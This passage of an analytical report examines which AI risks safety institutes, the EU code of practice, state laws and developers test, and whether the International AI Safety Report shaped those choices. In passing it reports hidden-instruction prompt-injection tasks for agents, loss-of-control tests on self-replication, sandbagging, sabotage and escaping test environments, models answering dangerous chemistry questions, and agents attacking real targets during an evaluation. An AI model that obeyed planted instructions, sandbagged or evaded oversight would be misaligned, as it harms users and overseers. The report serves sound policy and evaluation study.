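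The centre's public work in 2026 focuses on weapons and hacking. In July, it and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models at cyber tasks. In October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions developed with the centre about chemical procedures that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on draft guidance for uplift studies.

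These publications give an incomplete picture of what the centre tests. AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and that in August members of Congress had started asking why. The centre has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

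Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told AP that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, the focus on national security would explain why the public tests are about chemistry and hacking.

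### Joint tests by the Network

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Japan, Canada, Australia and the EU's AI Office have taken part in its joint tests, which focus more on how to test than on which model is most dangerous.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and knowledge in fourteen languages, none of which is a dangerous capability. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the members wanted to learn how to run the same test in different countries, so it did not matter that two of the three tests were probably too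 easy for the model.

The institutes got different results from the same model. On the mathematics test, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the US 96.4%. When the teams compared their code, they found they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how long it could reason. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the US team scored 82.7 out of 100 and the British team 73.3, mainly because the US team gave the model more detailed instructions and had it reason step by step. A gap this large could decide whether a model appears to cross a danger threshold. The model also did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

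Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The other participants were Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department explains that people use AI in many languages, so safety checks have to work for all of them. The pilot's results for Yoruba and Swahili are enough to explain the Network's interest in languages, so that interest need not have come from the section on bias in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

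The same nine members, without the US, ran the third exercise, on AI agents, and published the results in July 2025. The UK led a part on cybersecurity and Singapore a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested a large closed-weight model and a smaller open-weight one in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Fraud and leaks each had 79 tasks, most of which the institutes adapted from public datasets. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation.

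Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. The third kind of task had no attacker. For example, a user asked the agent to post several messages, one of which contained a password. The agent failed if it simply refused these harmless requests, because a safe assistant that won't do any work is not useful.

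Two other models judged the results, and people who knew the languages checked them. Singapore AISI later reported that agents have difficulty handling sensitive data even in ordinary work, and that automated judgments may differ from people's on whether an agent behaved safely. The test used simulated tools, which prevented real damage but made the tasks less realistic.

Seah and colleagues chose the subjects after reviewing research on agent safety and risks in common use. Criminals already used AI to write phishing messages, and companies were starting to use agents as personal assistants and in customer service, where they handle private information. The European Commission called the subjects "priority risk areas". The choice of tasks also depended on what was available. Of the 158 tasks on fraud and leaks, 32 came from AgentHarm, a dataset that UK AISI had helped to create, so its earlier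 work partly determined what nine members tested.

Singapore and South Korea followed up with a smaller exercise on leaks during routine work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* gives two reasons: researchers had studied such leaks less than deliberate attacks, and the previous exercise had shown that agents struggled with them. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published their results in June, four months after the report dropped its section on privacy. They probably planned the exercise before then, so it is only weak evidence that dropping the section did not discourage such tests.

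According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, the Network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became its coordinator. The Network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document includes a section on setting objectives and selecting tests.

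### The tests and the report's eight risks

The table matches published work to the eight risk sections of the 2026 edition. It is not a complete inventory, so "no example" doesn't mean that no institute has tested for the risk.

| Risk in the 2026 edition | UK AISI | Other institutes and joint tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Whether models help with requests about crime; three fraud and cybercrime scenarios | Network test of agents and fraud |
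| Influence and manipulation | Political persuasion experiments | No example |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks | US–UK assessment of Kimi K3; Network test of agents |
| Biological and chemical risks | Science questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting | DualChem, by Scale AI and the US centre |
| Reliability challenges | Plans to track harm from unreliable outputs | Network pilot on false answers; Singapore–Korea test of accidental leaks |
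| Loss of control | Self-replication, sandbagging, sabotage and escape from test environments | No example |
| Labour market impacts | Pilot study of productivity | No example |
| Risks to human autonomy | Studies of emotional dependence and sycophancy | No example |

UK AISI has done some work on every row, but far more on some than on others. Its agenda mentions more than 80 automated cyber tests, while the labour market row consists of one pilot study and a plan to collect data. A productivity study measures only part of the risk, because a company whose workers become faster may dismiss some of them or take on more business.

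### What could explain the choices

In their published explanations of their choices, UK AISI, Singapore and the Network do not say that the report led them to add, drop or reweight a domain. UK AISI writes that it has adjusted its programme as AI and its risks changed, and also to fit "government and international priorities". "International priorities" could include the report, but could equally refer to a summit or a request from an ally. The lack of an explicit statement, like a missing citation, is only weak evidence that the report had no influence.

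UK AISI's societal resilience domain is the best candidate for the report's influence on testing. The institute defines it as risks that emerge when AI systems "are deployed widely and interact with economic and societal structures", which is very close to the report's definition of systemic risks. The domain was new in 2025, after two editions of the report had used the systemic risks category. However, the institute had already listed societal impacts in 2023, and in October 2024 it offered grants for research on "systemic AI safety". The interim edition was five months old by then and may have supplied the word "systemic". If so, it affected how the institute described and organised an existing interest. The domain also omits copyright and the environment, although the early editions had sections on both.

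The report covered bias in May 2024 and again in January 2025, but UK AISI still left it out of its domains in May 2025. Coverage in two editions was therefore not enough to keep bias on the institute's list. The report dropped its own section on bias nine months later, in the narrower 2026 edition, so the institute's decision cannot have been a response to that edition.

National security explains more of the pattern. It is one of UK AISI's stated criteria, and the institute's British partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence laboratory. The public American tests also fit this explanation. It accounts less well for UK AISI's research on sycophancy and on whether people become attached to chatbots, unless "security" covers almost any harm. UK AISI justifies its work on human influence partly by arguing that large-scale manipulation could destabilise society, which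 is closer to the usual meaning of security.

Staff expertise probably does more to keep domains on the list than to put them there. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an institute of roughly 100 people that includes weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers, whose skills are poorly suited to studying copyright, for example. But the British government chose weapons and hacking as priorities in November 2023, when it had just set up the institute, and much of the hiring came later.

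Agreements with developers affect which models an institute can test and how thoroughly. The British and American institutes could not have tested o1 before its release in 2024 without access from OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI work with UK AISI voluntarily, so in principle a company could refuse a test it disliked. There is little sign that this determines which subjects the institute tests, since its 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers societal resilience as well as dangerous capabilities. Institutes can also test open-weight models such as Llama and Kimi K3 without permission, and they have mostly tested them on the same subjects.

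New capabilities are the influence on testing with the most direct evidence. Singapore says it tested accidental leaks because agents had struggled with sensitive data in the previous exercise. UK AISI tested Astra after seeing agents attack real targets during one of its own evaluations, although it has not said that the incident was the reason for the test. In both cases, the testers learned of the problem from their own work before they could have read about it in an annual review.

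## What AI developers test and what the rules require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale harm from such models. The Act leaves most of the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Commission published the final version in July 2025. Three earlier drafts are also public, so readers can see how the experts chose the risks and look for where the International AI Safety Report might have affected the choice.

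### The four specified risks in the EU code

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which include making it much easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
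- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do

Signing is voluntary, and the legal duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the four risks. The experts who led the drafting expected these rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in scope.

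All four subjects also appear in every edition of the International AI Safety Report, which lists three of them under malicious use and the fourth, loss of control, under malfunctions. None is in the report's third category, systemic risks, although the code calls everything on its list a systemic risk.

The report and the code define risks differently in ways that matter to testers. The report has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on radiological or nuclear ones. Under the code, loss of control requires only that people can no longer reliably direct a model. The break-in at Hugging Face arguably fits this definition better than the report's stricter one. The code defines manipulation more narrowly than the report discusses it. A companion app that makes its users lonelier would probably fall outside the code's definition, unless somebody used the app to change what a large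 population believes.

### What a signatory has to do

Under the code (Samwald et al.), a company about to release a model with extensive knowledge of biology first writes scenarios for how the model could lead to serious harm, such as a small group with little laboratory training using it to produce a pathogen. The company then gathers information that does not depend on its own model, for example from research literature, incident databases or interviews with experts. Then it tests the model. The code suggests methods such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and uplift studies, and requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities.

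The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express this estimate as a number or a grade such as "moderate" or "critical". It compares the estimate with risk tiers, which it must define by what a model can do, and it must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the company decides in advance what to do if a later model reaches it. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards or restrict the release, then assess the model again. Before it puts the model on the market, it sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test.

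Much of the code concerns the quality of the tests. Testers have to work at least as hard to get dangerous behaviour out of the model as a realistic attacker would, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for testing most risks with most methods. They also expect a test team to have relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years of work in the field.

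Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or the company searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified.

The same steps apply to the other three specified risks, but the tests would differ. For loss of control, it matters whether a model tends to deceive its users or resist changes to its goals, as well as whether it can. A test of manipulation would need long conversations, because the definition emphasises repeated exchanges in which people may not notice the influence. For cyber offence, testers have to give the model tools comparable to an attacker's.

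Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, but testing for these is much less certain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights among those signatories are expected to identify. The company lists possible risks, analyses them, and decides which are systemic for its model, a decision it does not get to make about the four. If it concludes that discrimination is not systemic, the code does not oblige it to run the full assessment for discrimination, although it must describe to the AI Office how it identified the risks. If it accepts an additional risk as systemic, it may use other criteria instead of capability tiers when tiers are unsuitable.

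### How the list changed between drafts

The experts began with six risks in November 2024 and ended with four. The table shows what happened to each risk and whether the drafters mentioned the International AI Safety Report when they explained their list.

| | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
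| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Under loss of human oversight | Under loss of control | Under loss of control |
| Discrimination | Yes | Yes | Optional | Not among the four |
| The report in the explanation of the list | No mention | One of four examples of international guidance | No mention | No mention |

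The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already contains all four of the final risks. The drafters had started work only in October, with nearly 430 submissions from a public consultation. They described the CBRN risks as "dual-use science risks". The interim edition and the UK government's discussion paper of October 2023 both use that phrase as a heading, so the drafters could have taken it from either. They removed it from the item in the next draft.

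The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which the Commission dates to 19 December 2024, contains the clearest evidence that the report had some influence on which risks were chosen. To identify the risks on their list, the drafters considered, among other things, whether a risk was "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks and guidance". They gave four examples of such guidance: a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process, the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, an interim report by a UN advisory body, and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

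This is better evidence than an ordinary citation because the drafters link the report directly to their choice of risks. They used it as one check on whether a risk was widely recognised, but they might have chosen the same risks without it. The G7's Hiroshima code already covered weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves in October 2023, before Bengio's team had written any of the report.

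Recognition in the report was also far from enough to get a risk onto the list. The interim edition covered thirteen risks, and the drafters selected five. They chose mostly on the basis of other considerations, asking whether harm could happen quickly, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people or events could cause a great deal of it. They also asked whether a developer could assess the risk by examining its model, and whether existing work had shown that at least parts of the risk could be assessed. A cyberattack on a power grid fits all of these criteria well, while a slow decline in jobs for young writers fits most of them poorly.

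Because the report's writers considered existing work when choosing which risks to include, subjects that companies and institutes were already testing, such as hacking and biology, had an advantage. A risk that nobody had yet developed tests for would have been harder to include, whatever the writers thought of it.

The second draft may contain one more trace of the interim edition. Its list of additional risks that signatories would have to consider included "single points of failures" caused by reliance on a small number of models, and the interim edition has a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The resemblance is weak evidence because the expression is common in engineering. The third draft's list no longer included it.

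### Why discrimination left the list

In March 2025, less than two months after the first full edition of the report came out, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". That edition had a full section on bias, with new evidence since the interim edition. This suggests that the drafters were not following the report when they decided how to list risks.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives two reasons. The first is to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, which is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. The second is that other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Act's own rules on AI systems, deal better with some of the risks previously considered. Neither reason depends on how strong the evidence of bias is, which is the sort of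 question the report could have helped answer.

The drafters removed the considerations that had mentioned the report, explaining that practical considerations may change and may depend on a company's situation. The third draft still cites the report in its glossary, which adopts the report's definition of "fully open" models and matches its own definition of "open-weight" to it. The glossary cites the report more often than the second draft's passage on international guidance did, but only to define these two terms, while the earlier passage was about which risks companies would have to test for.

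They also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control", the term the report uses. They said stakeholders had found the original label clearer.

Several civil society groups used the report to try to reverse the decision. Their joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), protested that fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had become voluntary considerations. (CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation.) The groups wrote that the draft diverged from an international consensus such as the report's, and quoted the report's finding that harms from biased outputs and sexual deepfakes were already well established.

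This is a rare case in which people publicly invoked the report to change what developers would have to test. They failed to get their main demand, since the final code still has four specified risks and discrimination is not one of them. They may have had a smaller success, as the final list of dangerous capabilities includes those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", an item missing from the third draft. But it is hard to credit the report for that addition, because the letter contained several other arguments and representatives of the EU's lawmakers had sent the Commission their own complaint on 25 March.

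The dispute was mainly about how to read the law. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition expressly covers effects on fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 mentions bias and privacy. The drafters relied on another part of the definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The fact that simple software can also discriminate supports their reading. But the second draft had noted that one biased model could pass illegal discrimination on to many products built on it, a danger of scale that a single employer's simple program does not pose. A review of the science can establish that models are biased, but not whether a bias that older software shares is "specific" to advanced models in the legal sense.

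### Where the EU list came from

The European Parliament approved the text of the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the interim edition came out. The Act's Recital 110 already covered nearly everything on the code's first list. Even automated AI research is close to one of the recital's risks, that models could copy themselves or train other models.

The recital describes these as risks that "international approaches" had identified up to then. In the final code, Samwald and colleagues also write that they took international approaches into account, and they refer to the recital. Several of the recital's risks also appear in the White House commitments of July 2023, including a model's control of physical systems and its ability to copy itself. So the code's list of risks most likely came from the 2023 lists by way of the Act. The report entered this process late, as one of several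 documents that confirmed the choice of risks.

### What the shared authors can show

Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, and Daniel Privitera was one of its vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake chaired the group on governance. All three also worked on the International AI Safety Report, so it is clear even without a citation that the drafters knew the report. This overlap may well be why the interim edition was among the four documents in the second draft.

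It is much harder to say what the report added to what these people already knew. Bengio would have brought his views on loss of control to Brussels even if no government had commissioned a report from him. He may have learned something while preparing it that changed his advice on the code, but the drafts contain no sign of this. Risk identification was in any case the task of a different working group, led by Matthias Samwald, although the chairs and vice-chairs of all three safety groups signed the final chapter.

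The drafters also heard from many other people. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, around 1,000 stakeholders attended the first plenary in September 2024, of whom 4 percent represented model providers. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held separate workshops with the providers. With so many contributors, three shared names are weak evidence that a particular sentence came from a particular source.

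The code may have influenced the report rather than the reverse. In the statement published with the final code, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Seven months later, the 2026 edition of the report adopted a similar limit and dropped its section on bias, but kept its sections on the code's four risks. Bengio's name is on both texts. He may have carried the criterion from one to the other, or he may simply think that expert attention is most valuable at the frontier. He did not mention the code when he explained the report's narrower scope.

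### American state laws

California and New York have also written lists of severe AI risks into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.

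The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The table compares the EU code with SB 53's definition and New York's original one.

| Risk | EU code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
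|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Expert-level help with creating or releasing one | Creation or use of one |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Only as a crime that the model commits without meaningful human intervention |
| Loss of control | Yes | Evading the control of the developer or user | Only as a crime that the model commits without meaningful human intervention |
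| Manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Discrimination | Not among the four | No | No |

Neither state uses the report's three categories, and California's treatment of hacking does not fit them. The report places cyberattacks under malicious use, where a person directs the attack, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who learned from a model how to hack and then did the hacking himself would be a standard example in the report but would fall outside this part of California's definition. A developer that followed the definition closely would put more effort into testing autonomous agents than into measuring how much a chatbot helps a human hacker.

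The International AI Safety Report is linked to SB 53 through the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The group cited the safety report in its final report of June 2025, and the legislature referred to the group's work in SB 53. Rishi Bommasani, one of the group's writers, had also worked on the safety report and was a vice-chair for the EU code.

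But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the interim edition. That bill already singled out CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model commits autonomously. The risks in SB 53 clearly come from that list, so the choice of risks predates the report. The report may have helped the working group argue that frontier AI needs rules of some kind, and the group's emphasis on transparency did affect the form of the law.

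### What moved the developers

According to the 2026 edition of the report, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. It is hard to tell why companies cover biological weapons, hacking and some form of autonomy, because the report, the EU code and the companies' earlier policies all include them. Manipulation is a more useful case, because companies have disagreed about it and have changed their minds.

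OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its four risk categories. OpenAI stopped tracking it as a category in April 2025. By then, two editions of the International AI Safety Report had included a section on the manipulation of public opinion, the second less than three months earlier. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU code had made it one of the four specified risks. In November 2025, another developer's framework listed the EU code's four risks as its primary categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

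The timing suggests that the law had more effect than the report. A leading company dropped manipulation when only the report covered it, and others added it after the code made it compulsory. But this is only three companies, and Google DeepMind had studied manipulation for some time, so it may have added the category because of its own research. OpenAI has also signed the code, so it must now assess harmful manipulation for the European market, whatever its own framework covers.

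The companies' earlier practice explains much of the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, observed during the drafting that the code "largely draws on" what companies were already doing and on voluntary international commitments. CDT and its co-signatories quoted and disputed one argument for the narrower third draft, which was that compliance should be as easy as possible and that "many companies are already using" such a framework. They replied that only one of the industry frameworks in question seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google and Meta left out bias and discrimination. If the drafters started from those frameworks, they also carried over the omissions.

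This makes it hard to separate the law's effect from existing company practice for the older subjects. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 already covered bioweapons and autonomous models, so the law mostly confirmed what the company was doing. The law's effect should be largest at companies that had tested little before the code, since they had to do more because of it.

Competition probably affects how much companies test more than which risks they test for. A company that spends a month on biological tests while its rivals release their models is at a disadvantage, which a common minimum such as the code's 20 business days reduces. The exemption for models no riskier than an already assessed one can reduce testing, because a company that follows a competitor with a slightly weaker model may be able to skip outside evaluators if it knows enough about the earlier model to make the comparison.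 Neither effect favours one of the four risks over the others.

Incidents are a stronger competing influence on what gets tested, and the code gives them a formal role. A serious incident or near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework, and signatories must consider such events when they identify risks. The incident may involve a similar model from another company. After the attack on Hugging Face, any signatory with comparable agents had reason to ask whether its tests would have caught the behaviour, and had to answer before any edition of the report could cover the attack.

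The report could still affect the part of the process that companies decide for themselves. Samwald and colleagues suggest literature reviews for gathering information about a risk, and the report is an obvious place to start. A company looking for systemic risks beyond the four might read the 2026 edition's section on human autonomy and decide to study whether its users become dependent on its model. The code also tells signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office and from bodies the Office endorses for this purpose, such as the Network of institutes. The European Commission could pass on findings from the report in this way.

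Companies have to describe in their reports to the AI Office how they identified additional risks and why they accepted or rejected them, so evidence of this kind of influence would be in those reports. Outsiders may see only a summary. The AI Office can compare the full reports, so it can tell much better than outsiders whether a developer added a test because of the International AI Safety Report.

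## Why some risks have many tests and others few

Institutes and developers say they put much of their testing effort into hacking, weapons and loss of control. Well-known public tests show almost the opposite. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) found that 88.2% of the questions in six benchmarks had some connection to harmful manipulation, and only 0.4% to loss of control. The difference comes mostly from what the paper counted.

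### What the counts found

Prandi and colleagues began with the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report in public documents. They left out coding and mathematics tests and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. This gave them 194,955 questions. More than half came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 30% came from BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous.

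A language model labelled each question with the abilities and tendencies that the EU code tells developers to consider. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand as a check, and the model mostly agreed with them. The code doesn't assign these abilities and tendencies to its four risks, so the researchers did this themselves and then added up the labels.

| Risk in the EU code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions directly about the dangerous ability |
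|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight or self-replication |

The total for manipulation is high because Prandi and colleagues included questions about bias and hallucination, which is a model's tendency to present false information as fact. A wrong answer to a factual MMLU question counted as a hallucination, so an ordinary exam question could count as evidence about manipulation. Most of the questions under loss of control come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories, so they would reveal very little about whether an agent obeys its operator.

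It is also unsurprising that exam questions don't test self-replication, since a model has to act to copy itself. UK AISI had 11 tasks for this by 2025, but the study's sample didn't include them. The sample also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that Prandi and colleagues themselves say OpenAI and Anthropic use. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR, but reply that the public can't rely on evidence it can't see. This is a fair point about accountability, but leaving these tests out limits what the study can show about where testers put their effort.

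*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looked at published evaluations instead of questions. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. The sample had 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Annotators scored each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

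Part of this gap probably comes from the sampling. Developers' reports were included regardless of content, while most outside studies were found by searching for one of the seven subjects. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, so a detailed account of a bad test could score 3, and a good test that a company kept private would score 0. Reuel and colleagues excluded tests by UK AISI and METR because these covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Their study can therefore be used to compare bias with privacy, but not to compare either with hacking. It also leaves out employment, as does the EU code's list of four risks, so neither this study nor one based on that list can show how few tests there are for effects on jobs.

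Two counts from 2026 use whole benchmarks as their unit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. These categories describe how well researchers understand a risk, and don't show how many benchmarks deal with cyberattacks, for example.

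*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks into ten types of risk. It finds that the field disproportionately tests dangers from outside the agent, such as a malicious user or a hidden instruction in a web page, and pays less attention to dangers that come from the agent itself. The paper covers only agents, and it warns that counting benchmarks often makes coverage look deeper than it is.

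### Why counts and effort differ

Some questions take very little work to produce. A tester can write one ambiguous story about two people and turn it into hundreds of questions by changing their age, religion or nationality. Tests of weapons risks can take months of work without adding anything to a count of questions. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), testers evaluate misuse through automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. A count like Prandi and colleagues' could include only the automated assessments.

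*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of these larger studies. Non-experts planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had the model from the start, another never had it, and a third made a plan without it and then revised it with the model's help. The model gave expert-level instructions in all four domains, but by one measure it materially improved the plans only for radiological weapons. A set of questions could have detected the instructions but not whether the plans improved.

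Public counts also tend to understate how much testing covers the most dangerous subjects, because institutes such as UK AISI keep much of that work confidential.

Two tests under the same heading may also have little in common. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) groups existing benchmarks under the EU code's four risks. Under manipulation, one test asks a model who the role models of a given nationality are, and another attributes a famous quotation to the wrong author. These may reveal bias or whether a model accepts false claims, but neither measures whether it can persuade people. UK AISI's persuasion experiments do measure that, and they need human participants.

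Li and colleagues checked whether different benchmarks rank models similarly for safety. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering three types of risk and found a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and values close to 0 mean no agreement. Four benchmarks are a small sample, and a model can reasonably be good at refusing criminal requests and bad at spotting hidden instructions. Still, it makes little sense to count benchmarks as if each added the same amount of safety testing.

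### What makes a risk testable before release

Testing a model before release is most useful when testers can trace the harm to that model, give it a task with a measurable result, and expect the result to affect the release. If many products and institutions contribute to a harm, a test of one model may miss most of the causes. Without a measurable task, testers have to rely on their opinions. If the developer would release the model in the same form whatever the result, the test may add to knowledge but won't protect anyone from that release.

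Cyberattacks meet these conditions well. Testers can give two models the same tools and the same simulated network, so a difference in results comes from the models. The task has a clear end, such as stealing a particular file. The developer can respond to a high score by adding safeguards or restricting access, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model under its Project Glasswing programme. But such tests measure only part of the risk. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more, which depends on how quickly organisations repair their software as well as on what the model can do.

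Loss of control meets the conditions less fully. Testers can measure whether a model can copy itself or disable a monitor, but finding out whether it would do so unprompted is harder. Deciding which situation to test is also hard. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer calls exact scenarios of loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", although the same developer had published a step-by-step account of how a biological attack might happen.

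The danger also depends on where people use the model. Bengio and colleagues say the relevant features are how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model that fails a test may be fairly safe as a customer service chatbot but dangerous with access to cloud computing. The developer can act on the result by limiting the model's permissions, but researchers don't yet know what score should count as too risky.

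### Jobs and human autonomy

Labour market impacts almost completely fail the traceability condition. A publisher that stops hiring junior writers may have used several models, and it may also have lost readers or faced higher interest rates. Uuk and colleagues found that large-scale societal risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. Withholding one model would do little to help the writers if the publisher could buy a similar one from another developer.

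Testers can measure whether a model can do a writer's tasks, but they can't tell from the score alone what will happen to the writer's job. According to research that Bengio and colleagues report, the effect depends on which tasks AI automates. When it automates the more expert tasks in a job, more people can do the job, so employment tends to grow while wages fall. When it automates the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more skill, so wages tend to rise while employment falls.

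Economists use employment data instead. They sort occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and compare employment in more and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. Because the occupations are in the same economy, the comparison helps separate the effects of AI from those of a general recession. It is less reliable if something else affected the more exposed occupations at the same time.

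Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment. But other studies found that employment fell among young workers in the most exposed occupations and held steady or grew among older ones. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Scarce data on which occupations actually use AI makes these results harder to interpret, because a highly exposed job may be in a company that hasn't adopted it.

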